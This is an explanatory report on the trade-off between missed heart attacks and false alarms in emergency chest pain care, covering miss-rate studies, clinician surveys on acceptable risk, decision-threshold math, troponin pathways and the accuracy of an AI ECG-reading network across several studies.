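|---|---|---|---|
| Pope and colleagues | Heart attack, sent home | 889 people with heart attacks | 2.1% |
| Five studies pooled by Newman-Toker and colleagues | Sent home 7–30 days before admission | People in hospital with heart attacks | 1.5% |
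| Waxman and colleagues | Extra discharges shortly before admission | Medicare patients in hospital with heart attacks | 2.3% |
| Admissions study in the 2022 review | Admitted with a diagnosis other than ACS | People admitted with heart attacks | 25.6% |
| Discharge study in the 2022 review | Returned with a heart attack | 325,088 people sent home with chest pain or breathlessness | 0.16% |
| Canadian study in the 2022 review | Admitted within 30 days with heart attack or unstable angina | 498,291 people aged 40 or over sent home after chest pain | 0.7% |
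| Insurance database cited by First10EM | Admitted with a heart attack within 7 days | About 421,000 emergency patients with chest pain | 0.11% |

Miss rates also vary widely between hospitals. In one study in the 2022 review, the share of heart attacks missed ranged from 0% to 29%. Some of that spread must be chance, since a small hospital that misses two of seven heart attacks has a rate of 29%. But chance probably doesn't explain all of it, because the Canadian researchers found that patients discharged from busier departments were less likely to die or return with ACS, even after adjustment for other differences.

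Doctors also make the opposite error. In three studies in the review, 14% of the patients whom doctors sent for emergency catheterisation with a suspected STEMI turned out not to have one.

### A policy of 1–2%

In 2018, the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) stated in its policy on suspected acute coronary syndrome without ST elevation that most patients and providers would accept a missed diagnosis rate of 1% to 2%, measured by major adverse cardiac events within 30 days. ACEP endorsed the HEART score on that basis. Its *Non–ST-Elevation Acute Coronary Syndromes* gives an expected event rate of 0% to 2% after a low score.

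ACEP does not appear to have revised the policy, as its website still carried the 2018 version in December 2025. ACEP also co-issued a 2025 guideline, summarised in *Management of Acute Coronary Syndrome* (2026), but it covers how to manage patients who have ACS. The 2021 US chest pain guideline sets a stricter limit than the policy, at 1% for people sent home.

Even specialists mix up the miss rate among people having heart attacks with the rate among patients sent home. Christian Tomaszewski, the policy's lead author, says in *Despite Excessive Testing for Low-Risk Chest Pain, EDs Still Miss Some Myocardial Infarctions* (2019) that doctors miss up to 1–2% of heart attacks. He also says that 1–2% of discharged chest pain patients will have a heart attack or die within 30 days. The HEART score in the earlier table missed 4% of the people with ACS, but those misses made up 1% of the people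 sent home, so it meets a 2% limit only if the limit applies to people sent home.

Inoue and Minamino make a similar comparison when they write that the goal was a miss rate below 1% but the actual rate is above 2%. In the 2021 guideline, the goal concerns the risk to people sent home, while Waxman's 2% is a share of people in hospital with heart attacks. Doctors may still be falling short of the goal, but comparing these two numbers can't show that.

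### What doctors say they would accept

Surveys have not supported the policy's claim about what most providers would agree to. For *Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home* (2021), Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues surveyed 509 people at an emergency-medicine conference in 2018, before ACEP released its policy. About two-thirds were senior doctors. Respondents had to imagine a fit person of 50 to 60 with symptoms suggesting ACS, and choose the risk of a missed cardiac event within 30 days at which they would stop investigating and send the person home.

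Nearly half (47%) chose 0.1% or 0.01%, and 29% chose 1% or 2%. Only 32 of the 509 would accept 2% or more, although 2% is within the policy's range.

A repeat survey at the same conference in 2021 gave almost the same result. *What Is the Acceptable Miss Rate for a Major Adverse Cardiac Event* (Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues, 2022) found that half of the respondents would accept a miss rate of no more than 0.1%, while 31% were comfortable with 1–2%. There is no sign that the policy had changed doctors' views. But only 126 of the 2,187 online attendees answered, and fewer respondents worked in the United States than in the first survey, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed.

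These doctors want a lower risk than the usual methods achieve. Samuels and colleagues give 30-day to six-week event rates of 0.8% to 1.7% after a low HEART score, and 0.4% after a low score on the HEART Pathway, which adds a second troponin test. A doctor who held to a 0.1% limit could not send anyone home based on either score.

Family doctors have fewer tests available for chest pain, and fewer of their patients have the disease. Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues (2018), in *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, surveyed 313 family doctors in the Netherlands. For patients without typical symptoms of acute coronary syndrome, 34% would accept a 0.1–0.5% risk of missing it, and 37% would accept a risk of 0.5–1%. Most thought that family doctors currently miss more than that, and the most common estimate was 1–2.5%.

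Harskamp and colleagues also asked doctors how many needless referrals they would accept for each case of ACS found, a question the American surveys had left out. The most common answer was 10 to 25, and three-quarters of the doctors set their limit at 50 or fewer.

It is hard to keep both missed cases and needless referrals low. Among patients with a 0.5% chance of ACS, referring all of them produces 199 needless referrals for every case. A doctor who accepts at most 50 per case can refer some of these patients only if the others referred have ACS much more often. Harskamp and colleagues conclude that clinical judgement alone can't meet both targets, since a miss rate below 1% would mean referring nearly everyone.

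The number of needless referrals per case of ACS depends on how common ACS is among patients with chest pain. If 5% have it, referring everyone produces 19 needless referrals per case, a ratio many of the doctors said they would accept. At 1.5%, near the bottom of the range for general practice, it produces 66. The ratio can therefore seem acceptable even when a practice sends every patient with chest pain to hospital.

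### Why doctors want a lower rate than their own policy

Doctors usually offer malpractice as the explanation. Weinstock and colleagues cite research in which missed heart attack led to more claims than any other condition. In the 2022 review, it ranked second to stroke among malpractice claims for serious harm, even though doctors miss a smaller share of heart attacks than of the other major emergencies. Heart attacks are common, so even a low miss rate leaves many injured patients, and doctors can still see heart attack as the diagnosis most likely to end in court.

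Samuels and colleagues report that more than 90% of physicians believe doctors order extra tests for fear of litigation. They did not ask their own survey respondents for reasons, so linking those answers to fear of litigation is conjecture. Weinstock and colleagues mention a more direct test, in which doctors judged that 29% of chest pain patients would not need admission if a miss rate of 1–2% were accepted. But they also cite research suggesting that having been sued does not necessarily change how a doctor practises. The worry seems widespread among emergency physicians, whether or not they have faced a claim.

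A published limit might therefore help doctors by giving them a standard to cite. Pines advises recording that a patient with a HEART score of 3 has a short-term risk of about 1%, because lawyers who later review the case will see that the doctor met the standard of care. But about 70% of the clinicians in the 2018 survey chose a limit below 1%, which weakens that protection because a plaintiff can find an expert who also favors a lower limit.

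Regret would probably push doctors the same way even if nobody sued. When someone dies after being sent home, the doctor can identify the decision and the hour it was made. When a patient stays in hospital unnecessarily and catches pneumonia or breaks a hip, the harm comes later, often under another team, and the admission still looks prudent. Weinstock and colleagues cite an estimate that preventable harm contributes to the death of one in 164 hospital patients, or 0.6%. The average inpatient is much sicker than the fit 55-year-old in the survey, so his risk would be lower. But admitting him still carries some risk, which a doctor has to weigh against the 0.1% chance of a cardiac event. The survey question did not mention the risk of admission.

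False alarms are also harder to study than misses. Researchers can find missed heart attacks by searching billing records for patients who came back, but a computer search can't identify needless admissions as errors. Newman-Toker and colleagues found many more studies of missed disease than of false alarms. A commentator quoted by Advisory Board (2022) argued that catching everything would mean admitting hundreds or even tens of thousands of extra patients, some of whom would die of infections, falls or overly aggressive procedures.

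Greater caution does not reliably prevent missed heart attacks either. Inoue and Minamino describe a study of nearly 40,000 patients at 15 US emergency departments, in which some doctors admitted far more of their chest pain patients than others did. The patients of doctors who admitted more were no less likely to die or have a heart attack within 30 days.

None of these surveys included patients, although ACEP claims in its policy that most patients would accept a miss rate of 1–2%. Harskamp and colleagues left patients out because they were studying doctors' attitudes. But they concluded that research cannot determine how many needless referrals are acceptable to avoid one missed case, and that people outside medicine should help set that number.

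## Why does cutting missed heart attacks produce more false alarms?

With the same evidence, doctors can miss fewer heart attacks only by referring more people who aren't having one, so someone has to decide how many needless referrals are acceptable. A risk score, a troponin value or a doctor's impression places patients on a scale from reassuring to alarming, and on all of these scales people with ACS overlap with people without it. Patients above a chosen cut-off stay in hospital. Lowering the cut-off catches more people with ACS, but also more people who have the same scores and no ACS. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) explained that when a test gives a range of values, doctors can move the cut-off to suit their goals, but they gain sensitivity by giving up specificity.

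### Two overlapping bell curves

Suppose a program scores 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have ACS. The scores of the 900 without ACS form a bell curve, and the scores of the 100 with ACS form another of the same width, centred two standard deviations higher. (About two-thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its centre.) This would be a good test, because if you picked one patient from each group at random, the one with ACS would have the higher score 92% of the time.

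To catch 90 of the 100 people with ACS, the hospital has to set its cut-off 1.28 standard deviations below the centre of their curve. That cut-off is only 0.72 standard deviations above the centre of the curve for people without ACS, so about 24% of them score above it, which produces 213 false alarms.

| Sensitivity | Missed cases | False alarms | Chance of ACS for a patient exactly at the cut-off |
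|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 213 | 6% |
| 99% | 1 | 565 | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 776 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 0 | 900 | 0% |

A tenth of a missed case means one miss in every 10,000 patients. Going from 90% to 99% sensitivity finds nine more cases and adds 352 false alarms, or 39 per extra case. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 234 false alarms per extra case. The number rises because few people with ACS have scores that low, while many people without it do. A bell curve never reaches zero, so the only cut-off that misses nobody also flags all 900 people without ACS.

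Real scores don't follow perfect bell curves, so the exact numbers would differ, but real patients show the same trade-off. In *Comparison of the European Society of Cardiology 0/1-Hour and High-Sensitivity Troponin*, Glaeser, Lopez-Ayala and colleagues (2026) applied two published sets of rules to the troponin results of 4,663 emergency patients, 663 of whom were having a heart attack without ST elevation. With one manufacturer's blood test, the European rules cleared 52% of patients and missed none of the heart attacks, while the Scottish rules cleared 72.5% of patients and missed 1.9% of the heart attacks. The Scottish rules therefore spared about 950 more people further testing, but cleared about 13 people who were having heart attacks. With another manufacturer's test, the difference disappeared.

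### How sure should a doctor be before acting?

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer devised the standard method for choosing a threshold. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, derive it from the four possible outcomes of a decision to treat. Let *U*₁ be the value of treating someone who has the disease, *U*₂ of treating someone who doesn't, *U*₃ of leaving a sick person untreated and *U*₄ of leaving a person without the disease untreated. If the chance of disease is *p*, the expected values are:

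treat: *pU*₁ + (1 − *p*)*U*₂

don't treat: *pU*₃ + (1 − *p*)*U*₄

The benefit of treatment, *B*, is what a sick person gains from it, or *U*₁ − *U*₃. The harm, *H*, is what a person without the disease loses from it, or *U*₄ − *U*₂. The two choices are equally good when *pB* = (1 − *p*)*H*, which gives a threshold of

*p* = *H* / (*H* + *B*).

Above that probability, the doctor should treat. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* gives two examples. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

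Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of untreated people with a disease come to serious harm, that treatment halves this risk, and that treatment seriously harms 1% of those who receive it. Treating 100 people with the disease prevents ten injuries and causes one, a net benefit of nine. Treating 100 people without the disease causes one injury with no benefit. The threshold for treatment is therefore a 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, probability of disease. A patient who considers the injury from treatment half as bad as the injury from the disease should accept treatment at a probability of 5%.

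The formula also gives the weights implied by each cut-off in the table. The cut-off with 90% sensitivity is right for a hospital that considers the benefit of catching a case about 16 times as large as the harm of a false alarm. The ratio is about 130 for 99% sensitivity and about 590 for 99.9%. Many of the American emergency doctors in the 2018 survey would stop investigating only once the risk fell to 0.1% or lower. That threshold is right only if the benefit of catching a case is at least 999 times as large as the harm of a false alarm.

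Under a zero-tolerance standard for missed cases, any number of false alarms is acceptable to prevent one miss. In the formula, *B* becomes unlimited while *H* stays the same, so the threshold falls to zero. The doctor must then treat everyone whose chance of disease is above zero, which in an emergency department is everyone with chest pain. That would be acceptable if treatment were harmless, but *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* notes that every treatment does some harm. The strictest standard also forbids false alarms, which makes *H* unlimited too. The formula then has no answer, and a doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis has no permissible choice.

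Djulbegovic and colleagues acknowledge that doctors have made little use of the model, partly because its thresholds often look implausible compared with the ones doctors use. They think one reason is confusion between the chance of having a disease and the chance of being harmed by it. In the invented example, the threshold is a 10% chance of disease. Since 20% of untreated patients with the disease are harmed, this equals a 2% chance of harm. Chest pain scores mostly predict cardiac events over the next month, so a doctor who follows the model exactly would act at a predicted risk of 2%, and may look five times as cautious as it recommends.

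Doctors evaluating chest pain usually have to decide whether to test before they decide whether to treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) therefore sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, and treats without waiting for a test above the upper one. Testing is worthwhile only between the two.

Kline, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching*, calculated a lower threshold of 2% for ACS. In 7,059 emergency patients, 601 of whom had ACS, they compared two ways of estimating who fell below it. A program that matched each patient to earlier patients with the same eight characteristics put 1,670 people below 2%, and 28 of them had ACS. An older equation put 244 people below 2%, and four had ACS. A hospital that used the equation would miss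 24 fewer people with ACS than one that used the program, but it would test about 1,400 more people who didn't have ACS. The hospital would not see this difference in its post-discharge event rate, which would be 1.6% with the equation and 1.7% with the program.

### What a false alarm costs

*Feasibility and Impact of the Combined Application of Coronary CT Angiography With the HEART Pathway* reports that more than half of US emergency patients with chest pain stay for further assessment, and that fewer than 10% of those who stay turn out to have acute coronary syndrome (ACS). The rest take up beds and staff time and face the risks of the tests, including radiation from CT scans.

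The first randomised trial of the HEART Pathway, which MDedge summarises, shows roughly how much testing this involves. Doctors at a North Carolina hospital used the Pathway for half of 282 patients and usual care for the others. Within 30 days, 177 patients had a stress test, a heart scan or an angiogram, and 154 of them had negative results. Of the 26 who had invasive angiography, ten had no severe narrowing of a coronary artery. Angiography can cause bleeding or damage an artery, and blood thinners for suspected ACS can also cause bleeding.

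Two patients in the Pathway's low-risk group had abnormal stress tests. One had an angiogram, which showed no coronary disease. The other's cardiologist presumed that the result was false. Neither had a cardiac event within the month. The trial did not measure anxiety, but an abnormal heart test would probably frighten someone who came in with a strained muscle. ECG software can cause a more expensive false alarm by prompting staff to call in the emergency artery-opening team.

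False alarms also affect other patients. *Effectiveness of rapid rule-out strategy for acute coronary syndrome in the emergency department* lists crowding among the results of routinely admitting low-risk patients. In the North Carolina trial, the median stay was about 26 hours for high-risk patients and six for low-risk ones. In the bell-curve example, going from 90% to 99% sensitivity finds nine more cases but adds 352 false alarms. If each of those occupied a bed for an extra 20 hours, together they would fill about 290 beds for a day. This estimate is probably too high, because the trial's high-risk group included the people who really were having heart attacks. When beds are full, the next patient with a heart attack may wait longer for an ECG. The harm of a false alarm therefore grows with the number of false alarms a hospital already has, although the formula treats it as fixed.

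### Doctors who test more than the protocol advises, and less

Doctors in the North Carolina trial were free to ignore the Pathway, and did so for 28 of their 141 patients, or 20%. In 19 of these cases they were more cautious, keeping low-risk patients in hospital when the Pathway recommended sending them home. The other nine were high-risk patients who left early without the recommended tests, one of them apparently against medical advice. None of the 28 had a major cardiac event within 30 days. If doctors had followed the Pathway every time, 47% of patients would have gone home early instead of 40%.

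The extra caution does not seem to have helped those 19 patients. But seeing no events in only 28 departures from the Pathway is compatible with a true rate as high as 12%, so the trial can't show that ignoring the Pathway is safe. Hill, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the same point about the trial's size in *Adherence to Accelerated Diagnostic Protocol for Chest Pain in Five Emergency Departments in Canada*, and their own results are less reassuring.

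Researchers examined the records of 14,027 patients in and around Edmonton after the hospitals introduced a troponin protocol. Doctors followed the protocol for 36% of the 5,065 patients whose results called for further steps. They nearly always did so when troponin was very high. When the first value was low but detectable, they took the required second sample in only 6.6% of cases. Of the patients with such a value and no second test, 4.5% had a major cardiac event within 30 days, compared with 1.7% of the patients the protocol classed as low risk.

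Some of that difference would probably have remained even with a second test, because the untested group included people whom the test would have moved out of the low-risk category. The study can't show how many events a second test would have prevented. Hill and colleagues suspect that doctors skipped the second test partly because of crowding, and patients who didn't receive the full protocol left almost four hours sooner. If they are right, needless testing of some patients could add to crowding and so contribute to missed heart attacks in others.

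### Better evidence, and the patients it leaves undecided

To reduce both kinds of error at once, a hospital needs evidence that separates the two groups better. If the bell curves were three standard deviations apart instead of two, one cut-off would give three missed cases and 118 false alarms, compared with ten and 213 for the original test. Moving the cut-off to miss fewer cases would still add false alarms, but there would be far fewer of them for any given number of misses.

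One example is EDACS, a chest pain score that doctors combine with an ECG and two troponin tests taken two hours apart. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) pooled 12 studies in *A systematic review of the applicability of emergency department assessment of chest pain* and found a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 58%. Among the 1,000 patients in this report's first table, those rates would mean three missed cases and 378 false alarms, compared with four missed cases and 499 false alarms for the HEART score alone. The comparison is loose because the studies covered different patients and EDACS's results varied a good deal between them.

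Most of the improvement in recent years has come from troponin tests. The first tests for one form of the protein could detect it only above 50 nanograms per litre of blood, and current high-sensitivity tests can detect 3. *The Evolution of Accelerated Diagnostic Protocols for Suspected Myocardial Infarction* (Hatherley, Collinson and colleagues, 2026) explains why this allows a faster decision. A very low first value makes a later rise unlikely, and after a heart attack troponin climbs steadily enough at first that the change over one hour can be used instead of the change over three or six. The European Society of Cardiology's 0/1-hour pathway relies on both facts. Staff take one sample on arrival and another an hour later, and use the two values to place the patient in a rule-out, observation or rule-in group.

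A meta-analysis that Hatherley and colleagues cite found that the rule-out step catches 99.1% of heart attacks. The rule-in step has a specificity of 94.0%, and 65.1% of the people it flags are having a heart attack. The two steps use different cut-offs, so 99.1% and 94.0% are not the sensitivity and specificity of a single decision. Patients who fall between the cut-offs are neither ruled in nor ruled out.

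One study in the review, of 1,320 patients, shows how much depends on those patients. Its published percentages imply the following counts.

| Group | Heart attack | No heart attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | 1 | 785 | 786 |
| Observation | 59 | 259 | 318 |
| Ruled in | 169 | 47 | 216 |
| Total | 229 | 1,091 | 1,320 |

A hospital that sent the observation group home would miss 60 of the 229 heart attacks. If it treated everyone in that group as having a heart attack, it would miss only one, but it would have 306 false alarms instead of 47. It would still flag only 28% of the people without a heart attack, whereas the invented test, with its original pair of bell curves, would flag nearly three-quarters at the same sensitivity. Two troponin samples are much better evidence than the invented test, but the hospital still faces the same trade-off for about a quarter of the patients.

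The rule-out step has looked weaker in some other studies. In *Sex and race differences in the performance of the European Society of Cardiology 0/1-h algorithm*, 13 of 821 patients in the rule-out group (1.6%) had a heart attack or died of a cardiac cause within 30 days. Troponin also can't rule out unstable angina. Inoue and Minamino report that 6.7% of the rule-out group at their hospital had a procedure to open a coronary artery, most of them within a month. All of these patients had a HEART score of 4 or more, so a doctor who also used the score would have had a reason to keep them.

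More sensitive rules do not necessarily lead to better outcomes. In the meta-analysis, the one-hour pathway caught 99.1% of heart attacks and an older three-hour version caught 93.7%, which suggests that hospitals using the older one were missing many more. The PRESC1SE-MI trial compared the two in practice across 67,624 patient visits at 20 hospitals in 11 countries, according to the laboratory magazine CLP. In August 2026 the European Society of Cardiology announced that the two pathways had proved equally safe. Doctors using the slower pathway may have caught the remaining cases from the patient's history and ECG, which most of the earlier studies could not fully take into account. The trial also found that the faster pathway did not shorten stays or send more people straight home.

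The size of the observation group varies between studies. *Association of accompanying dyspnoea with diagnosis and outcome of patients presenting with acute chest discomfort* tested the pathway on people who were also short of breath. The observation group included 26% of these patients, and 18% of that group were having heart attacks. In *Comprehensive validation of early diagnostic algorithms for myocardial infarction in the emergency department*, a smaller study, the observation group included 40% of patients. Patients in the observation group are often older or have kidney or heart disease that keeps their troponin slightly raised.

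Doctors seem to have no settled way of handling patients in the observation group. *Identification of patients with suspected NSTE-ACS in the observe zone* followed 961 of these patients. Doctors admitted 52% and sent 48% home. Only 7.2% had had a heart attack, but 5.1% of the 961 died within a year. Guidelines advise a third troponin test at three hours, then a scan or stress test if the diagnosis is still unclear. *Validation of the 0/3-h algorithm and the APACE criteria to triage patients* (2025) calls the evidence for longer troponin testing sparse. Inoue and Minamino cite an analysis in which the safest cut-off for the third test had a sensitivity of 93.3% and left about half of the patients in the observation group.

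## Where do programs that read ECGs get heart attacks wrong?

Troponin blood tests can take hours to confirm or rule out a heart attack, and a patient with a blocked coronary artery loses heart muscle in the meantime. Staff can record an ECG within minutes, so they usually rely on it to decide whether to call in the emergency team that opens blocked arteries. A false activation occurs when they call the team for a patient who turns out to have no blocked artery to treat. The opposite error leaves someone with a blocked artery waiting for more tests.

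### Fixed limits and trained networks

A standard ECG has twelve leads, each showing the heart from a different angle. Conventional software measures the height of the ST segment in each lead and compares it with fixed limits. Lindow, Nyström and colleagues (2026) give the usual limits in *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction by an Artificial Intelligence*. The segment must rise at least 1 mm in two neighbouring leads, except in two leads at the front of the chest, where the limit is 2 mm for men of 40 and over, 2.5 mm for younger men and 1.5 mm for women. A 58-year-old man whose ST segment rises 1.9 mm in those two leads, and nowhere else, does not have a STEMI by these rules, even if a coronary artery is completely blocked.

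An acutely blocked coronary artery often doesn't produce the required ECG pattern. A heart attack caused by such a blockage is called an occlusion heart attack (OMI), whatever the ECG shows. In one series cited by *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory*, only 67 of 108 people with OMIs met the STEMI criteria. *From STEMI to occlusion MI* describes pooled trials of people whose heart attacks had not met the criteria. A quarter of them had a completely blocked artery when doctors eventually looked, and this group's death rate was nearly double that of the others. According to *Occlusive Myocardial Infarction*, the ECGs of such patients may show subtler signs, such as abnormally large T waves (the bump after the ST segment).

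Developers build a neural network without written limits, by giving it thousands of tracings labelled with the correct answers and adjusting it until its outputs match them. Powerful Medical, a company in Bratislava, developed a network called Queen of Hearts from more than 18,000 ECGs, with answers taken from angiography. According to *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (Sharkey, Herman and colleagues, 2026), a tracing counted as an occlusion if the angiogram showed a newly diseased "culprit" artery with reduced flow, or one with normal flow in a patient whose troponin was very high. The network produces a score from 0 to 1 and normally flags scores above 0.5.

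This lets the network use patterns across several leads that nobody has written into a rule, but it also makes errors harder to explain. In *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*, Choi, Seyam and colleagues (2026) point out that vendors do not disclose how several of these programs work. They also describe ECG networks that were built to detect one heart condition but produced output that tracked other heart conditions just as closely.

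Lindow and colleagues show the ECGs of two patients with occlusion heart attacks. One was a 68-year-old woman whose ECG did not meet the STEMI criteria. Conventional software suggested early repolarisation, a harmless variant, but Queen of Hearts gave her a score of 0.93. The other was a 62-year-old man whose ECG met the criteria. Conventional software suggested a possible heart attack, but Queen of Hearts gave him a score of 0.49, too low to flag one.

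### Conditions that imitate a blocked artery

Early repolarisation is one of several conditions that can raise the ST segment while the arteries are open. Others include thickened heart muscle, often caused by high blood pressure, and left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical system. The usual STEMI limits don't apply to patients with either of these last two conditions, or to patients with a pacemaker setting the rhythm.

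Cooper, Genova and colleagues (2025), in *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, tested Queen of Hearts on 304 patients for whom a Houston hospital had activated its emergency team. Of these activations, 118 were false, most often because of thickened heart muscle or ECG changes after a cardiac arrest. The network correctly cleared 15 of the 17 patients with thickened muscle, all seven with left bundle branch block and all three with paced rhythms. It did worse after cardiac arrest, clearing nine of 16 patients, and it cleared only five of 14 whose ST changes had no clear explanation and one of four whose artery had gone into spasm.

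The perfect result for bundle branch block is less impressive when compared with the results from Sharkey and colleagues, who studied 2,523 activations at three centres in the American Midwest. Among their 35 patients with both bundle branch block and a culprit artery, the network detected 20. A program that cleared almost everyone with this pattern would do very well on Houston's false activations but miss many real heart attacks.

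Many of the imitators are themselves harmful. Takotsubo syndrome, a sudden weakening of the heart that often follows severe stress, injures heart muscle and raises troponin without a blocked artery. The network flagged 78% of the Midwestern patients who had it, and 67% of those with inflammation of the heart and its lining. Earlier studies had found no ECG feature that reliably separates such patients from people with a culprit artery. Some of these errors are probably irreducible, in the sense used earlier, for a program that receives only the ECG. An angiogram can distinguish the two groups, but better ECG reading was supposed to spare patients without a culprit artery that procedure.

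Sharkey and colleagues reported a specificity of 80%, because the network gave a negative result for 106 of the 133 people who had neither a culprit artery nor a raised troponin. Their calculation left out 314 patients who had a raised troponin but no culprit artery. With those patients included, the network gave a negative result for 227 of 447, or 51%. The 80% figure measures how well the network identifies people who are not having a heart attack, while the 51% figure measures the share of false activations it could prevent.

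Better ECG reading could not prevent every false activation. Gibson, Al Kindi and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a Cloud-Based Care Coordination Platform on False Cardiac Catheterization Laboratory*, examined 49 activations that a Montreal hospital had cancelled before any procedure. In 26, the patient had something other than ACS, such as an irregular rhythm or an old heart attack that had left the ST segment raised. Another 15 patients had ACS but could wait for treatment. Six had dementia, advanced cancer or another serious illness that made the procedure unsuitable, which an ECG would not show.

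Published rates of false activation range from about 5% to 40%, partly because studies define false activation differently. Gibson and colleagues cite a US registry in which 14% of activations were false. The rate fell to about 9% when patients with positive blood tests but no culprit artery were not counted as errors.

### Where the 7.9% comes from

The best-known result for Queen of Hearts is a fall in false positives from 41.8% to 7.9%. The American College of Cardiology's *AI ECG Better Detects Severe Heart Attacks in Emergency Setting* (2025) summarises the study behind it, which used US registry data on 1,032 emergency activations. Angiograms and blood tests confirmed a STEMI in 601 patients and ruled it out in 431. On the first ECG, the network detected 553 of the 601 (92%), while standard triage detected 427 (71%).

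The 7.9% is consistent with the 81% specificity that Choi and colleagues give for the study if it is a share of all 1,032 patients, which is about 82 people. Those 82 are 19% of the 431 without a STEMI, so the network flagged about one in five of the people it should have cleared. If the 7.9% were a share of only those 431, the specificity would be 92%.

The 41.8% is also a share of everyone in the study (431 of 1,032). Everyone was in the study because doctors or paramedics had activated the team for them, so standard triage had flagged all 431, as well as all 601 people with a STEMI. The headline comparison therefore counts every false alarm that standard triage raised, but only the heart attacks it found on the first ECG.

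Choi and colleagues also report a specificity of 29% for standard triage. If that figure is for the first ECG, triage had flagged about 306 of the 431 by then.

| US registry, 1,032 activations | STEMIs found | False alarms | False alarms as a share of all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts, first ECG | 553 | about 82 | 7.9% |
| Standard triage, first ECG | 427 | about 306 | 30% |
| Standard triage, by the time of activation | 601 | 431 | 41.8% |

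When the two were compared on the same ECG, the network still made fewer errors of both kinds. But it reduced false alarms nearly fourfold, not fivefold as the announcement said. It would also have given a negative result on the first ECG of 48 people with a STEMI whom standard triage had found by the time of activation.

The college's announcement introduces the lead author, Robert Herman, as a researcher at a Belgian hospital. Powerful Medical's *PMcardio Reports Positive RCT Results and Late-Breaking Clinical Science for STEMI Detection* (2025) states that he is also the vendor's chief medical officer. Mohamad Alkhouli, a Mayo Clinic cardiologist who wrote the accompanying editorial, praised the work but urged caution because the developers had built the network to detect blocked arteries rather than STEMI.

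### Twenty heart attacks behind a sensitivity of 89.2%

In the Houston study, the network identified 86 of the 118 false activations and still flagged the other 32. It was most useful in cases where a more careful doctor might also have held back. It cleared 66 of the 76 activations that the researchers judged avoidable, compared with 20 of the 42 that had seemed reasonable at the time.

The network found 166 of the 186 people with occlusion heart attacks, a sensitivity of 89.2%. The STEMI criteria alone would have found 127. The network's misses matter most if a hospital plans to use it to cancel call-outs. Cancelling after every negative result would have stopped 86 needless call-outs and 20 necessary ones, so nearly one cancellation in five would have been a mistake. By the reasoning behind the treatment threshold, that policy makes sense only if delaying treatment for one blocked artery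 is less than 4.3 times as bad as one needless call-out. Few cardiologists would put the ratio that low. Cooper and colleagues say that doctors should not use the network as a stand-alone test.

Even the figure of 20 leaves out any patient whose blocked artery nobody recognised, because the study included only people for whom the hospital had activated its team. Cooper and colleagues warn that their data therefore can't show how sensitive ordinary care is. They also excluded 71 of the original 454 activations because the records held no ECG. Powerful Medical ran the network for them without knowing the patients' diagnoses.

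Case selection can be much stronger than this. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as "Normal"* took most of its cases from the blog of Stephen Smith, an emergency physician and ECG expert who holds shares in Powerful Medical. It included only cases in which conventional software had called the ECG normal but Smith had recognised a blocked artery from it. These cases show that conventional software can miss visible signs, but not how well a neural network performs when even an expert sees nothing.

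### The same network on 24,511 people with chest pain

Lindow and colleagues avoided most of this selection by running Queen of Hearts on the first ECG of 24,511 people who came to five Swedish emergency departments with chest pain in 2017 and 2018. Of these, 467 (1.9%) had an occlusion heart attack. The network found 243 and missed 224, a sensitivity of 52%. It also flagged 237 people without an occlusion, so 51% of its alarms were correct.

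The STEMI criteria did far worse on the same tracings. They detected 107 of the 467 cases and produced 504 false alarms, a sensitivity of 23% and a positive predictive value of 17%. The network missed seven of those 107 cases. But software applied the criteria using automatic measurements, and a human reader applying them would probably have found more cases and raised more false alarms.

One reason for the drop from 89% to 52% is that ambulance crews in Sweden take patients with an obvious STEMI straight to the catheterisation laboratory or the coronary care unit. This left the emergency department with heart attacks that had less typical tracings. In Houston, more than half of the patients had arrived by ambulance, and somebody had already found every case suspicious enough to activate the team.

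The same selection lowered the specificity in Houston. A doctor or paramedic had already been worried enough to trigger an activation for all 118 people without an occlusion, and the network ruled out an occlusion in 73% of them. Most people who come to an emergency department with chest pain have an ECG that looks nothing like a heart attack, and in Sweden the network ruled out an occlusion in 99% of those without one.

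The low base rate makes an alarm less likely to be right. Before the ECG, the odds of an occlusion in Sweden were about 1 to 51. An alarm from the network had a likelihood ratio of 53, so about half of its alarms were right. In Houston, the odds began at 186 to 118, and an alarm with the same ratio would be right 99% of the time. If the network had kept its Houston accuracy in Sweden, its likelihood ratio would have been only 3.3, and about 94% of its alarms would have been false.

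A low base rate also makes a negative result look better than it is. In Sweden, the network's negative predictive value was 99%, although it missed nearly half of the occlusions. A program that cleared everybody without reading the ECG would have been right 98% of the time. Choi and colleagues cite a study of patients with suspected high-risk ACS but no ST elevation, in which a first ECG had a negative predictive value of 57%, meaning that more than four in ten of the people cleared had a blocked artery.

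Lowering the network's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.05 would not have solved the problem. The network would have found 57 more of the 467 occlusions but still missed 167, and it would have raised 581 more false alarms. Some false alarms would have been useful, however, because 133 of the 237 people wrongly flagged at the normal cut-off were having a heart attack without a blocked artery and might have needed an angiogram within days.

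Three of the nine researchers on the Swedish study, including Herman and Smith, hold shares in Powerful Medical and helped design the study and interpret its results. The company ran the network on the ECGs without access to the diagnoses, and did not fund the work.

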